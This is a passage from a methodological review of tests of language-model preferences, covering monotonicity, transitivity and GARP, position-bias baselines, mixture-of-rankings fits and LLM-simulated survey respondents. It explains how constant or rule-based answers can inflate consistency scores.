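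Haiku's unchanging answer is more likely to come from a tendency to answer "yes" than from valuing clean water at more than $3,000 a year, which would have made even the highest tax acceptable. When Alexander and Kling asked for the maximum tax the household should accept, at an even higher income of $100,000, Haiku's median answers were between $575 and $1,650. The researchers also raise the possibility of a tendency to answer "yes" and plan to test it by swapping the order of the options, since the prompt always listed "No" first.

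Saturation is more plausible for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. They recommended "yes" at almost any price when the policy covered the household's own watershed, but did so less often as the tax rose when the policy covered a distant one. Since they responded to price in the distant case, higher taxes might also have changed their answers about the local policy.

The same study includes scenarios in which the household would get progressively more. A policy for the whole region should be worth at least as much as one for the local watershed it contains, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the regional policy less in five of eight comparisons. The researchers did not score a comparison if most answers stayed "yes" up to $3,000 for both policies. This is a good safeguard, because two flat curves would otherwise count as correctly ordered.

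### When utility rises with the number saved

Zhou and Ackerman report a much higher figure than any in the ladder study. They checked whether saving more members of the same religion, species or nationality had a higher fitted utility. The average rank correlation between the number saved and the utility was 0.9998 across seven models and three kinds of outcome, and the lowest average for any one model and kind of outcome was 0.9979.

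The models' choices clearly depended on how many were saved. If the models had always picked the same letter, the utilities would be in no reliable order. Random scores for even five different numbers would be in the right order only once in 120 times.

The result is compatible with the ladder study because the two differ in their tasks and measures. Zhou and Ackerman's outcomes contain explicit numbers, whereas Ajayi and colleagues excluded outcomes that vary only in quantity. A model may find it easier to compare 60 with 2 than "notably strong happiness" with "happy". A fitted utility also combines choices against many alternatives, so a dip in preference against one of them can disappear in the fit, while every such dip violates strict monotonicity.

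A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much the number matters. Utilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 would give a perfect correlation. In the published rankings, Qwen3.6 Plus gives one saved cockroach a utility of −2.49 and sixty a utility of −1.94. The order is right, but the gap of 0.55 is small next to the utility of 2.15 that the model gives one saved human.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) shows how little ratings can change with the amount at stake while staying in the right order. Models rated how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose between £0.20 and £12. In the fitted curves, strength of feeling is proportional to the amount raised to a power, and the exponents for nine models were between 0.01 and 0.37. With an exponent of 0.37, the sixtyfold increase from £0.20 to £12 multiplies strength of feeling by about 4.5. With 0.01 it adds about 4%, though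 ratings that followed the curve exactly would still have a rank correlation of 1 with the amount.

A model could also get the order right by following a simple rule, such as choosing the larger number. That rule can't explain all of Qwen3.6 Plus's choices, because the model ranks one human among the three best outcomes and sixty cockroaches among the three worst. But the model could still use the rule when both options involve the same species. Alexander and Kling similarly note that a model could pass their tests by recommending a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. The two newest models they tested always valued the policies more at higher incomes, as theory predicts. But between $35,000 and $75,000, a 1% rise in income raised the value by 1% to 2.2%, whereas studies of people usually find much less than 1%.

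Reversing the scenario can test whether a model follows the larger-number rule. The researcher can replace "60 people are saved" with "60 people die". A model that favors saving lives should now prefer the smaller number, while one that follows the rule will still choose the larger. The researcher can also add an irrelevant number, such as the page of the report that describes the rescue. Raising that number should leave the utility unchanged.

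## Consistency tests that a constant answer can pass

In the ladder study, a flat curve gets a perfect score because it never decreases. Fixed answers also score well on several other consistency tests, which check whether a set of choices could come from a single ranking or utility function. Researchers can run these tests without knowing any right answers, so they are attractive for questions of value.

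Transitivity requires a respondent who picks x over y and y over z to pick x over z. Independence from added options requires that adding z to a choice between x and y does not reverse the preference between them. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) applies similar logic to purchases: if someone buys one basket when they could have afforded another, their later purchases must not contradict that preference.

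### Transitivity when the model always answers "A"

Suppose a researcher has a model compare ten numbered charities in pairs, and the program always labels the lower-numbered charity "A". A model that always answers "A" will choose charity 1 nine times, charity 2 eight times, and so on. These choices form a perfect ranking, with no cycle in any of the 120 triples. Choosing by coin flip would produce a ranking without cycles about once in ten million attempts, so the result would look highly significant in a test against chance.

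If the researcher instead shows each pair once, in a random order, the same model's choices look random. The three pairs in a triple have eight possible combinations of winners, and two of these are cycles (x over y, y over z, z over x, and the reverse). On average, a quarter of the triples will therefore be cyclic, or 30 out of 120.

If the researcher shows each pair in both orders and averages the results, a constant answer ties every charity with every other at 0.5, so no pair has a winner and there can be no cycles. Choosing by coin toss, with one toss for each order, also produces few cycles. Half of the pairs tie, so all three pairs in a triple have a winner only one time in eight, and cycles make up about 3% of triples.

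The model's answers are the same in all three studies, but its rate of cycles is 0% in the first, 25% in the second and 0% in the third. A published rate of cycles is therefore hard to interpret unless the study describes the order of the options. If the order was fixed, the researcher can shuffle the list, repeat the comparisons and see whether the ranking follows the new order.

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, kept the two orders apart. Borrowing from order theory, the branch of mathematics that studies rankings, they set out five criteria for a consistent ranking:

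- Irreflexivity: no option ranks above itself.
- Asymmetry: if a ranks above b, then b does not rank above a.
- Transitivity: if a ranks above b and b above c, then a ranks above c.
- Independence: adding other options does not change the order of a and b.
- Reversibility: ranking from worst to best gives the reverse of ranking from best to worst.

They did not test irreflexivity further, because the models repeated an option in less than 1% of rankings. They tested the other criteria at temperature zero, giving 1,140 four-option knowledge questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

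The asymmetry score is the share of pairs on which a model chose the same option in both orders. It ranged from 67.1% for GPT-4o to 82.8% for the largest Qwen model. Random answers would score about 50%, and a model that always takes the first option would score zero. The researchers calculated transitivity separately for each order, so a model that always takes the first option would score 100. The models tested averaged between 89.1 and 96.9, compared with 59.4 for random answers.

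The models' transitivity scores are much closer to the maximum than to the random baseline, although the paper's abstract describes their transitivity as poor. The scores are still weak evidence of a stable ranking, because a model that always chose the first option would have scored higher. The asymmetry scores are more informative, and show that the models usually chose based on the options' content, but the options' order changed the answer on between a sixth and a third of pairs.

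Reversibility is also a useful test for fixed outputs. A model that always writes "A, B, C, D" will give the same list when asked for the worst option first, contradicting its original ranking. The five models gave consistent full rankings in only 28.3% to 44.6% of cases, but consistent top choices in 61.4% to 85.4%. The low figures for full rankings may be partly due to the questions used, since a question with one right answer provides little basis for ordering the three wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such questions are an imperfect substitute for preferences.

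### Adding and removing options

To test independence, Zhao and colleagues removed one of the four options and compared how the models ranked the other three before and after. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, the models scored between 64.9 and 81.3 when the removed option was a wrong answer, and between 49.7 and 65.9 when it was the right one. A model that always lists the options in the order it receives them would score 100 in both cases.

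*Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for the PrefGraph software package, reports a similar test of GPT-4o-mini on workplace decisions such as screening job applicants and handling support tickets. Each case had five possible actions. The model chose from every pair of actions and from five sets of three, and the software checked whether a single strict ranking could explain all 15 choices. At temperature zero, between 74% and 92% of cases passed, depending on the type of decision. The documentation acknowledges that a model can pass by always choosing the same wrong action.

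Job screening had the lowest pass rate and the most reversals. In one example, the model chose "phone-screen" over "hold", but chose "hold" when the menu also included "auto-reject". The documentation explains this as a compromise effect, a tendency to choose an option between two extremes. But the documentation lists the menus as "hold, phone-screen" and "auto-reject, hold, phone-screen". If the prompts used that order, a model that always chose the second option would have given the same two answers. Shuffling the options would distinguish between the two explanations.

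A model that always picks the same position can pass or fail this test, depending on the position. If the options keep their order, a model that always picks the first one never reverses a pair, but a model that always picks the second reverses the pair in the example above. A random chooser reverses a third of the pairs, because it has a one-in-three chance of picking the previously rejected option from the larger menu.

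### GARP and budget choices

In a budget experiment, the respondent divides a fixed income between goods, and the researcher varies the prices. Let p be the prices and x the quantities that the respondent buys. The choice of xₜ reveals a preference for xₜ over another basket xₛ if the respondent could have afforded xₛ:

pₜ · xₛ ≤ pₜ · xₜ

These preferences can form chains. If a chain shows that the respondent likes xₜ at least as much as xₛ, GARP requires that xₜ did not cost less than xₛ when the respondent chose xₛ. Otherwise the respondent passed over xₜ and paid more for a basket they had shown they liked no better.

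Suppose the income is 12, and the prices of two goods are (1, 2) in one question and (2, 1) in the other. The table shows how much of each good a respondent would buy under each of five rules.

| Rule | At prices (1, 2) | At prices (2, 1) | Satisfies GARP? | Utility the rule maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the money on each good | (6, 3) | (3, 6) | Yes | Product of the quantities |
| The same quantity of each good | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | Yes | The smaller quantity |
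| All the money on the first good | (12, 0) | (6, 0) | Yes | Quantity of the first good |
| All the money on the cheaper good | (12, 0) | (0, 12) | Yes | Sum of the quantities |
| Mostly the dearer good | (2, 5) | (5, 2) | No | None |

If the respondent spends half the money on each good, each basket would cost 15 at the other question's prices. That is over the budget, so the choices can't conflict. If the respondent chooses (2, 5) and then (5, 2), each basket would cost only 9 at the other question's prices. The respondent therefore chose each basket once when the other was affordable with money left over, so the two choices conflict.

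The usual measure of how badly choices violate GARP is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It is the largest number e between 0 and 1 that removes the contradictions when the researcher multiplies every budget by e before checking which baskets the respondent could have afforded. Choices that satisfy GARP have a CCEI of 1. The pair (2, 5) and (5, 2) has a CCEI of 0.75, because each rejected basket costs 9/12 of the income.

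The last column of the table follows from Afriat's theorem, by which purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that if a model passes GARP, no further test of rationality on the same data can reject it. This also applies to a model that splits its money in half without considering what the goods are, so the researcher has to collect different evidence to detect that rule.

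Andrews also proposes using 1 − CCEI as a penalty in training, so that models learn to make consistent choices. A model could reduce this penalty to zero by learning to split every budget in half. Andrews accepts that consistency isn't enough for good behaviour, and presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals.

### Power against random choosers

Economists knew that GARP could be easy to pass. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, introduced a check that became standard. The researcher simulates respondents who choose a random point on each budget line. The share of these respondents who violate GARP is the test's power against random choice.

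The two budgets above have very little power to detect random choice. At prices (1, 2), a random basket can contribute to a violation only if it contains at least 4 of a possible 6 units of the second good, which happens a third of the time. The same is true of the other budget with the goods swapped. A violation requires both baskets to meet these conditions, so its probability is 1/9, and random choosers pass 89% of the time.

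Adding budgets makes GARP harder to satisfy by chance, but adding goods to each budget makes it easier. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) give a two-budget example in which 82% of all possible choices satisfy GARP with two goods and about 95% with three. They prove that for a fixed number of budgets, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices stay bounded and continue to vary. The share rises because a violation requires spending to be concentrated on particular goods, and most ways of dividing money among many goods put only a little on each.

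Andrews expects GARP to be more demanding for language models in richer settings, partly because researchers can collect many more answers from them than from people. Crawford and Tian's proof suggests that extra answers will make the test more demanding only if they come from more budgets. If a model fills a basket of a hundred groceries five times, it will probably satisfy GARP whatever it chooses.

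High power against random choice does not ensure that a test will detect a fixed rule. A respondent who always splits the money in half satisfies GARP with any number of budgets, so the test has zero power against that rule. Hjertstrand (2021), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, developed finer measures in which the respondent allocates only a fraction of spending at random. These measures can show how much randomness a test would detect, but they don't help detect a fixed rule, which involves no randomness.

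### GPT-3.5's budget choices

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known GARP test of a language model in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 randomly generated sets of prices, and repeated this 100 times in each of four domains. Depending on the domain, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes.

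At temperature zero, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each domain satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was at least 0.997. People who did the same tasks in a parallel experiment averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. Chen and colleagues also ran Bronars' check, in which 99.9% of random choosers violated GARP, so GPT-3.5 was not choosing at random.

To test whether the model's choices were clustered in one place, the study checked whether the model bought relatively less of a good as the good's relative price rose. The average rank correlation between relative price and relative quantity was between −0.951 and −0.992, stronger than for people. But this check can't rule out a mechanical rule either. Always splitting the points 50–50 gives a correlation of exactly −1, because the same 50 points buy less of a good when its price rises.

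The estimates of GPT-3.5's preferences suggest a different rule. The researchers fitted a utility function with two parameters, a weight between 0 and 1 and a curvature that determines how strongly the respondent shifts towards the cheaper good. The weight applies to the better outcome in the risk domain, and to money today, money for oneself and meat in the other three.

| Domain | GPT-3.5: weight, curvature | People: weight, curvature |
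|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.508, 0.488 | 0.618, 0.335 |
| Time | 0.504, 0.466 | 0.513, 0.981 |
| Self and stranger | 0.512, 0.520 | 0.735, 0.330 |
| Food | 0.501, 0.491 | 0.583, 0.386 |

A 50–50 split of the points would give a curvature of 0, so GPT-3.5 was not splitting them evenly. If both parameters are 0.5, the respondent divides the points in proportion to how many units one point buys. For example, if a point buys 2 units of meat or 1 unit of tomatoes, two thirds of the points go to meat. The prompt gave prices as "1 point = X units", so a model could get close to all four pairs of estimates by copying the ratio of the two numbers.

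The estimates don't prove that GPT-3.5 did this, since a respondent with real preferences could have the same parameters. But it would be surprising if the same preferences applied to risk, patience, generosity and food, when the human estimates vary widely. GPT-3.5's choices also didn't change much when the decision-maker was described differently, for example as a child, an elderly person or a college graduate. A better test would change something that should affect its choices, for example by telling the model that the person eating the meal is allergic to tomatoes.

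Chen and colleagues found that the format mattered much more. The average CCEI fell to between 0.698 and 0.901 when they stated the same prices as "Y points = 1 unit", and to between 0.780 and 0.908 when they offered 11 baskets from each budget line instead of asking for an allocation. They suggest that in unfamiliar formats, GPT-3.5 falls back on phrases common in text, such as "50–50 split" for allocations and "all or nothing" for lists of options.

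However, if GPT-3.5 had always split the points in half, or always spent everything on the same good, its CCEI would have stayed at 1. Its scores fell, which suggests that it followed such habits only some of the time, and that a more rigid model would have appeared more rational. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest as a description of how models behave.

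### Several stable orderings

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that cycles in a model's choices may arise because the model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Researchers often treat these cycles as noise around one ranking. Suppose a model follows the ranking x, y, z in a third of its answers, y, z, x in another third, and z, x, y in the rest. It will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two thirds of the time. Voting theorists have long known that groups of consistent voters can produce such cycles.

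The researchers gave seven open models four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two American cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They answered every pair in both orders and four wordings, with random letters labelling the options.

To measure inconsistency, the researchers used strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses i over j and j over k at least half of the time each, it should choose i over k at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For items ranked by their overall share of wins, the deficit is the average shortfall:

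D = average over triples of max(max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0)

Even a model with a single ranking will have some deficit by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a curve in which one item's probability of beating another depends only on the difference between their overall shares of wins, then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the observed deficit was too large to be explained by chance.

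A model that always picks the first option would pass this test. When its answers are pooled over both orders, all of its choice probabilities are 0.5 and the deficit D is zero. In a single fixed order, its choices form a perfect ranking, and D is again zero. A low deficit is therefore no evidence that a model has preferences.

A high deficit doesn't prove that a model has several rankings either. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each fixed wording and order to rule out effects of the prompt, and the deficits remained significant. But fixing the order doesn't remove a bias towards the first position. For example, a model might have scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 for three items, which are always listed from lowest to highest, and a bias of 1 towards the first position. Under the additive formula used earlier for position effects, it chooses item 1 over item 2 in 60% of answers and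 item 2 over item 3 in 60%, but item 1 over item 3 in only 45%, so a single ranking with a position bias produces a deficit of 0.15.

The pooled test, which combines both orders, is better evidence because a constant pull can't cause violations in it. A pull that varies between pairs still can, and Yin and colleagues found that position effects vary with the quality of the options. The labels could also cause violations. The published algorithm draws two letters for each pair of items and uses them in every prompt for that pair. If each letter stays with its item when the order changes, a preference for certain letters would look like a preference for certain items, and the effect would differ randomly from pair to pair.

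The test also assumes that every item is equally noisy. In the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, each outcome has its own variance. Suppose outcomes i, j and k have average utilities of 2.1, 1 and 0, with variances of 4, 0.1 and 0.1. The model predicts that i beats j 71% of the time and j beats k 99% of the time, but i beats k only 85% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though there is only one set of utilities. Unequal variances can't produce a true cycle, however, and the researchers report one in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

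### The mixture model and its component counts

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five utility models, called components. For each answer, the mixture picks component k with probability πₖ, and that component chooses i over j with probability

α/2 + (1 − α) σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

where the scores θ and the random-choice rate α differ between components. The researchers added α because models often refuse a hard choice or state that they are choosing at random. But they fitted the mixture to counts pooled over both orders, so α can't distinguish a coin from a model that always takes the first option.

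They summarise each fit by its effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), the exponential of the entropy of the weights. This number is 2 for two equally common components and about 1.4 for a 90/10 split. Asterisks in the table mark fits that failed the paper's convergence checks, so their estimates may be unreliable.

| Model | Who to sacrifice | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
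| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Some components are easy to interpret. In the sacrifice task, Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking that protected children and pregnant women. Human answers to the same dilemmas had a similar main component (59% weight) and another that protected doctors and executives (26%). On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two components and 41st in its main one. The researchers interpret differences between components on factual tasks as persistent confusion about particular items, so several components don't necessarily mean several sets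 of values.

The main evidence for the mixture is that it predicted choices on held-out pairs as well as or better than a single utility model in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the sacrifice task. This makes it unlikely that random letter effects explain everything, because they wouldn't carry over to new pairs. Extra components didn't always improve predictions, however. On jokes and city populations the gains were small or absent, even though the fits had more than one component for five of the seven models on jokes and four on populations.

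A better prediction also doesn't establish that a language model switches between rankings. The standard utility model assumes a particular S-shaped link between differences in score and choices. If position bias makes close choices look like ties, the true link has a flat stretch in the middle, and several components could reproduce that shape even if the language model has only one ranking. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate multiple rankings from correlated noise, and that they have no independent evidence for the components, such as matching patterns in the language models' reasoning. They claim only that the language models behave as if they had several rankings.

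Several rankings can't be the whole explanation, because eight of the 28 fits have an effective count of 1.00 and the test within fixed orders still found significant violations in all eight. OLMo 3 7B had the largest excess deficit of the models listed for half-lives, but it had only one component.

Very high counts are uncertain too. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four components well, but it was less accurate with five and failed when random choice dominated. DeepSeek's count of 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, so it may reflect that limit. For a model that always takes the first option, the count would be meaningless, because many different mixtures can produce an even split on every pair.

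### Baselines from artificial respondents

Researchers can make consistency scores much easier to interpret by running three artificial respondents through the same design and publishing their scores next to the model's. The first respondent always picks the first option, the second picks at random, and the third follows a fixed rule based on a simple feature of the options, such as choosing the longer text or splitting every budget in half. None of them requires calls to a language model.

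The table does this for some of the results above. In the budget experiment, the letter-picker spends everything on the first good.

| Score | Tested models | Letter-picker | Coin | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same option chosen in both orders (Zhao and colleagues) | 67–83% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Transitivity within a fixed order (Zhao and colleagues) | 89–97 | 100 | 59 | 100 |
| Same full ranking from worst to best (Zhao and colleagues) | 28–45% | 0% | 4% | 100% |
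| Runs that satisfy GARP (Chen and colleagues) | 81–95% | 100% | 0.1% | 100% |

The comparison with a coin shows whether the answers have any structure. If the letter-picker scores as well as the model, as it does on transitivity within a fixed order, the researcher should change the design, for example by requiring the same choice in both orders. The fixed rule is harder to handle because it gets a perfect score on every row, and by Afriat's theorem no stricter test on the same budget choices would lower that score. To test whether a model follows such a rule, the researcher has to choose a specific one, such as copying the price ratio, and write new questions for which that rule and a sensible preference give different answers.

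## Simulated respondents who vary too little

When researchers use a model to stand in for a population, its preferences must be stable, but its answers must also differ between personas about as much as the corresponding groups of people do. Answers must vary among respondents who share a persona too, because real people of the same age, job and income disagree. A model that gives every persona one sensible answer would pass most of the tests described so far but still be a poor substitute for a survey.

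### Between personas, within personas and across questions

The variance of a set of survey answers has two parts:

total variance = variance of the persona averages + average variance within a persona

The first part is the between-persona spread and the second is the within-persona spread. This is the earlier variance split, with personas in place of scenarios. In the invented example below, four tenants and four homeowners rate a rent cap from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour).

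| Respondents | Tenants | Owners | Average | Between personas | Within personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Model that always answers 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that stereotypes | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Model that ignores the persona | 1, 3, 4, 4 | 1, 3, 4, 4 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

All four rows have the correct average. The last model also matches the total variance of the human answers, 1.5, so a researcher who checked only the average and total variance would accept it even though it ignores the difference between tenants and owners.

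The third requirement, correlation structure, concerns how answers to different questions are related. Suppose the four tenants also rate a tenants' union, and their answers in the same order are 2, 3, 5 and 4. The two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8. If a simulated group answers 2, 3, 4, 5 to the first question and 4, 2, 5, 3 to the second, each question has the right average and spread, but the correlation is zero. The sum of the two answers has a variance of 4.5 among the tenants but only 2.5 in the simulated group.

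### Early evidence

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 social-science questions. Its answers to several nuanced questions showed zero or near-zero variation, which they called a "correct answer" effect. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found that simulated survey answers varied too little and that results changed with the wording and timing of the prompt. According to *Plausible but Not Valid*, the simulated samples in Bisbee's study could match human averages and still misstate how answers depend on respondents' characteristics. Suchecki and Florès report that Boelaert and colleagues (2025) found low variance within each topic and a strong bias whose direction changed unpredictably between topics.

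Total variance can be too low because the personas are too similar to each other or because the simulated respondents within each persona are. A researcher can't tell which from total variance alone, and needs human answers matched to the same persona descriptions to separate the two.

### Answers too predictable from the persona

Suchecki and Florès gave two models a profile of each of their 14,000 survey participants. Each profile had 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts such as age and income, and ratings of 21 personal values such as following rules or caring for nature. Few people share all 31, so the researchers could not directly measure how much answers vary within a persona. Instead, they used regression to predict each answer from the profile and tested the predictions on respondents left out of the fit. They treated the predictable part of the variance as differences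 between personas and the rest as differences within them. The table gives averages over 15 questions, scaled so that the variance of the human answers is 1.

| Variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predictable | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total is close to the human one, but its composition resembles that of the stereotyping model in the invented example. The true imbalance is probably greater than measured, because the researchers ran Gemini at temperature zero. Most of its unpredictable 0.255 must therefore come from persona effects that the regression missed, rather than from anything like disagreement among people.

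On a typical question, carelessness and changes of mind would have to account for more than three quarters of the variance in human answers to fully explain why those answers are harder to predict than GPT-5-mini's.

The averages hide large differences between questions. When asked about their interest in politics, 33.2% of people chose "Quite interested", compared with 79.7% of Gemini's simulated respondents and 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's. A fifth of people said they were not interested at all, but almost no simulated respondents did. On whether children should learn obedience, by contrast, the persona alone produced more variance in each model's answers (1.22) than people's answers had in total. The options always appeared in the same order, so a bias towards a particular position in the list could have contributed to the near-constant answer about politics.

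The models' answers correlated only weakly with those of the people behind the profiles (0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini), whereas the regression reached 0.44. The regression is a fair benchmark for predicting individuals, but a low correlation doesn't show that a model represents a population badly. If a model drew its answers from exactly the right human distribution for each profile, its answer and the real person's would be independent draws, and their correlation would be only 0.19, the predictable share of the variance. Giving the expected answer for each profile predicts individuals best, but those answers vary too little to represent a population, so no single set of answers can be best for both purposes.

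Suchecki and Florès argue that the models' answers lie closer to the expected human answer for a profile than real people's answers do. The average squared distance from that expected answer is 0.808 for people, 0.829 for Gemini and 0.773 for GPT-5-mini, so the claim holds for both models only after Suchecki and Florès adjust each model's average on each question to match the human one. The distances then fall to 0.587 for Gemini and 0.434 for GPT-5-mini. But a constant answer would do even better on this measure. After the same adjustment it would equal the human average, and its distance would be the variance of the expected answers, about 0.2. GPT-5-mini clearly beats a constant answer on only one question, life satisfaction. The correlation with the expected answer is better evidence, since a constant answer has no correlation with anything. It is 0.59 for Gemini, 0.55 for GPT-5-mini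 and 0.44 for people.

The study uses the participation ratio to estimate how many independent patterns a set of answers contains. For k questions, the ratio equals k² divided by the sum of all squared correlations, including each question's correlation of 1 with itself. With 15 questions, it ranges from 1, if all answers are perfectly correlated, to 15, if they are uncorrelated. The ratio was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. These values imply a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 for people and 0.36 to 0.38 for the models. A higher ratio isn't always better, because answers chosen at random would produce a ratio close to 15.

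The gap in the participation ratio is also less certain than the gap in predictability, because random error in human answers weakens the correlations between them and raises the ratio. If 70% of the variance in each human answer were reliable, removing the error would lower the human ratio to about 7. If only half were reliable, the ratio would fall to about 4.7, below both models' uncorrected scores.

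### Reliability and response style

*Plausible but Not Valid* adds evidence from a longer questionnaire and many more models. The researchers had 37 models answer 68 questions about work as each of 100 Lithuanian employees. They also had real answers from those employees and 163 others. Each prompt described the employee with fields such as gender, age, education and role, but not personal values.

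To measure test–retest reliability, the researchers gave 30 of these profiles to each model 20 times. They report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance due to stable differences between respondents rather than differences between repeats. The median was 0.87 (range 0.52 to 0.93), compared with a published reference of 0.78 for people. Most models therefore distinguish the profiles consistently. But high reliability is not evidence of realistic spread. The stereotyping model in the rent-cap example would have an intraclass correlation of 1 even though its tenants all agree with one another.

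Simple agreement between repeats is even less informative. When Suchecki and Florès repeated 1,000 profiles three times with GPT-5-mini, answers on political interest agreed in 92.1% of pairs, the highest rate of the 15 questions. Yet that question had the lowest intraclass correlation, 0.645, because nearly everyone gave the same answer and much of the small remaining variation was noise.

The Lithuanian study found little acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content. On questions worded in opposite directions, the models shifted towards agreement by an average of 0.24 human standard deviations, though single models ranged from −0.54 to +1.26. The models differed more from people in how they used the scale. Their share of answers at the ends was 22 percentage points lower, and their share at the midpoint was 17 points higher. A simulated respondent's answers had a standard deviation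 of 0.79 across the questionnaire, compared with 1.19 for a person's.

The correlations were again too strong. A standard check compares the correlations between two groups of questions with the correlations within each group. By its usual threshold, people's answers failed to separate 4 of 12 pairs of groups (33%), while the models' answers failed to separate 67% on average. The researchers also fitted a regression to simulated answers to predict work performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees. Its average R² was −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average performance for every employee. A regression fitted to people's answers reached 0.28.

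### Detectability and a baseline without a language model

A simple classifier could tell simulated respondents from real ones almost perfectly. The median AUC across the 37 models was 0.99 and the lowest was 0.97 (0.5 is chance). The same classifier could not detect respondents generated by a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that imitates the share of people choosing each option and the correlations between questions. A copula does not use the meaning of the questions.

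The researchers also scored each set of answers from 0 to 1 for similarity to the human data. The score combines the distribution of answers, the correlations, the internal consistency of one scale, the estimated link from attitudes through engagement to performance, and differences between groups.

| Source of the answers | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| Copula fitted to all 263 people | 0.936 |
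| The 100 people's real answers | 0.886 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.824 |
| Best language model (MiniMax M3) | 0.814 |
| Average of all the models' answers | 0.560 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human distribution | 0.444 |
| Midpoint for every question | 0.099 |

The copula fitted to all 263 people has an unfair advantage, because the score compares its output with the answers used to fit it. The copula fitted to the other 163 is a better comparison. It scored about the same as the best model, and which of the two ranks higher depends on how the score weights its parts. The other 36 models scored lower than this copula, even though it doesn't process the questions. Drawing each answer separately scored much worse despite reproducing every question's distribution, which shows that a realistic sample depends heavily on the correlations between answers.

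This study doesn't find the strong exaggeration of personas that Suchecki and Florès report. When the researchers changed only an employee's role, between manager and non-manager, answers moved by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, against a real difference of 0.44 based on only 15 people with secondary education. The two studies used different profiles, which probably explains part of the contrast. In the European data, personal values explained over four times as much variance in the models' answers as in people's. The nine facts about a person's life explained only slightly more variance in GPT-5-mini's answers than in people's (0.081 against 0.059), but far more in Gemini's (0.221).

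### Different preferences, identical mathematics

Whether personas differ can also depend on the task. In *Two-Faced Social Agents*, Suresh (2025) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fifteen personas of low, middle or high socioeconomic status. Each persona answered 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, under three descriptions of the testing conditions. The personas also answered 16 questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk or how to spend a windfall.

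GPT-5 and Gemini answered every mathematics question correctly for every persona. Claude's accuracy was 95% for low-status personas and 91.1% for high-status ones, the reverse of the pattern among American students. The same reversal appeared when Claude was tested with a larger set of 45 personas. All three models expressed different preferences for different personas, though about half of the preference questions showed no significant difference between the status groups. The average effect size was between 0.52 and 0.58. The paper labels these effects d, a difference in standard deviations, but computes them with other measures, so their size is hard to interpret.

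Suresh describes the mathematics result as a collapse of the persona under cognitive load, but a ceiling effect would produce the same result. If a model solves every problem, its personas can't differ in accuracy, and telling it that a student is poor gives it no reason to get an equation wrong. Harder problems would remove the ceiling, and asking which answer the student would probably give would make it clear that the model should imitate the student rather than answer correctly. Until someone runs such a test, the result is mainly a reason not to use simulated students to estimate how hard an exam is.

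### Rankings that ignore the profile

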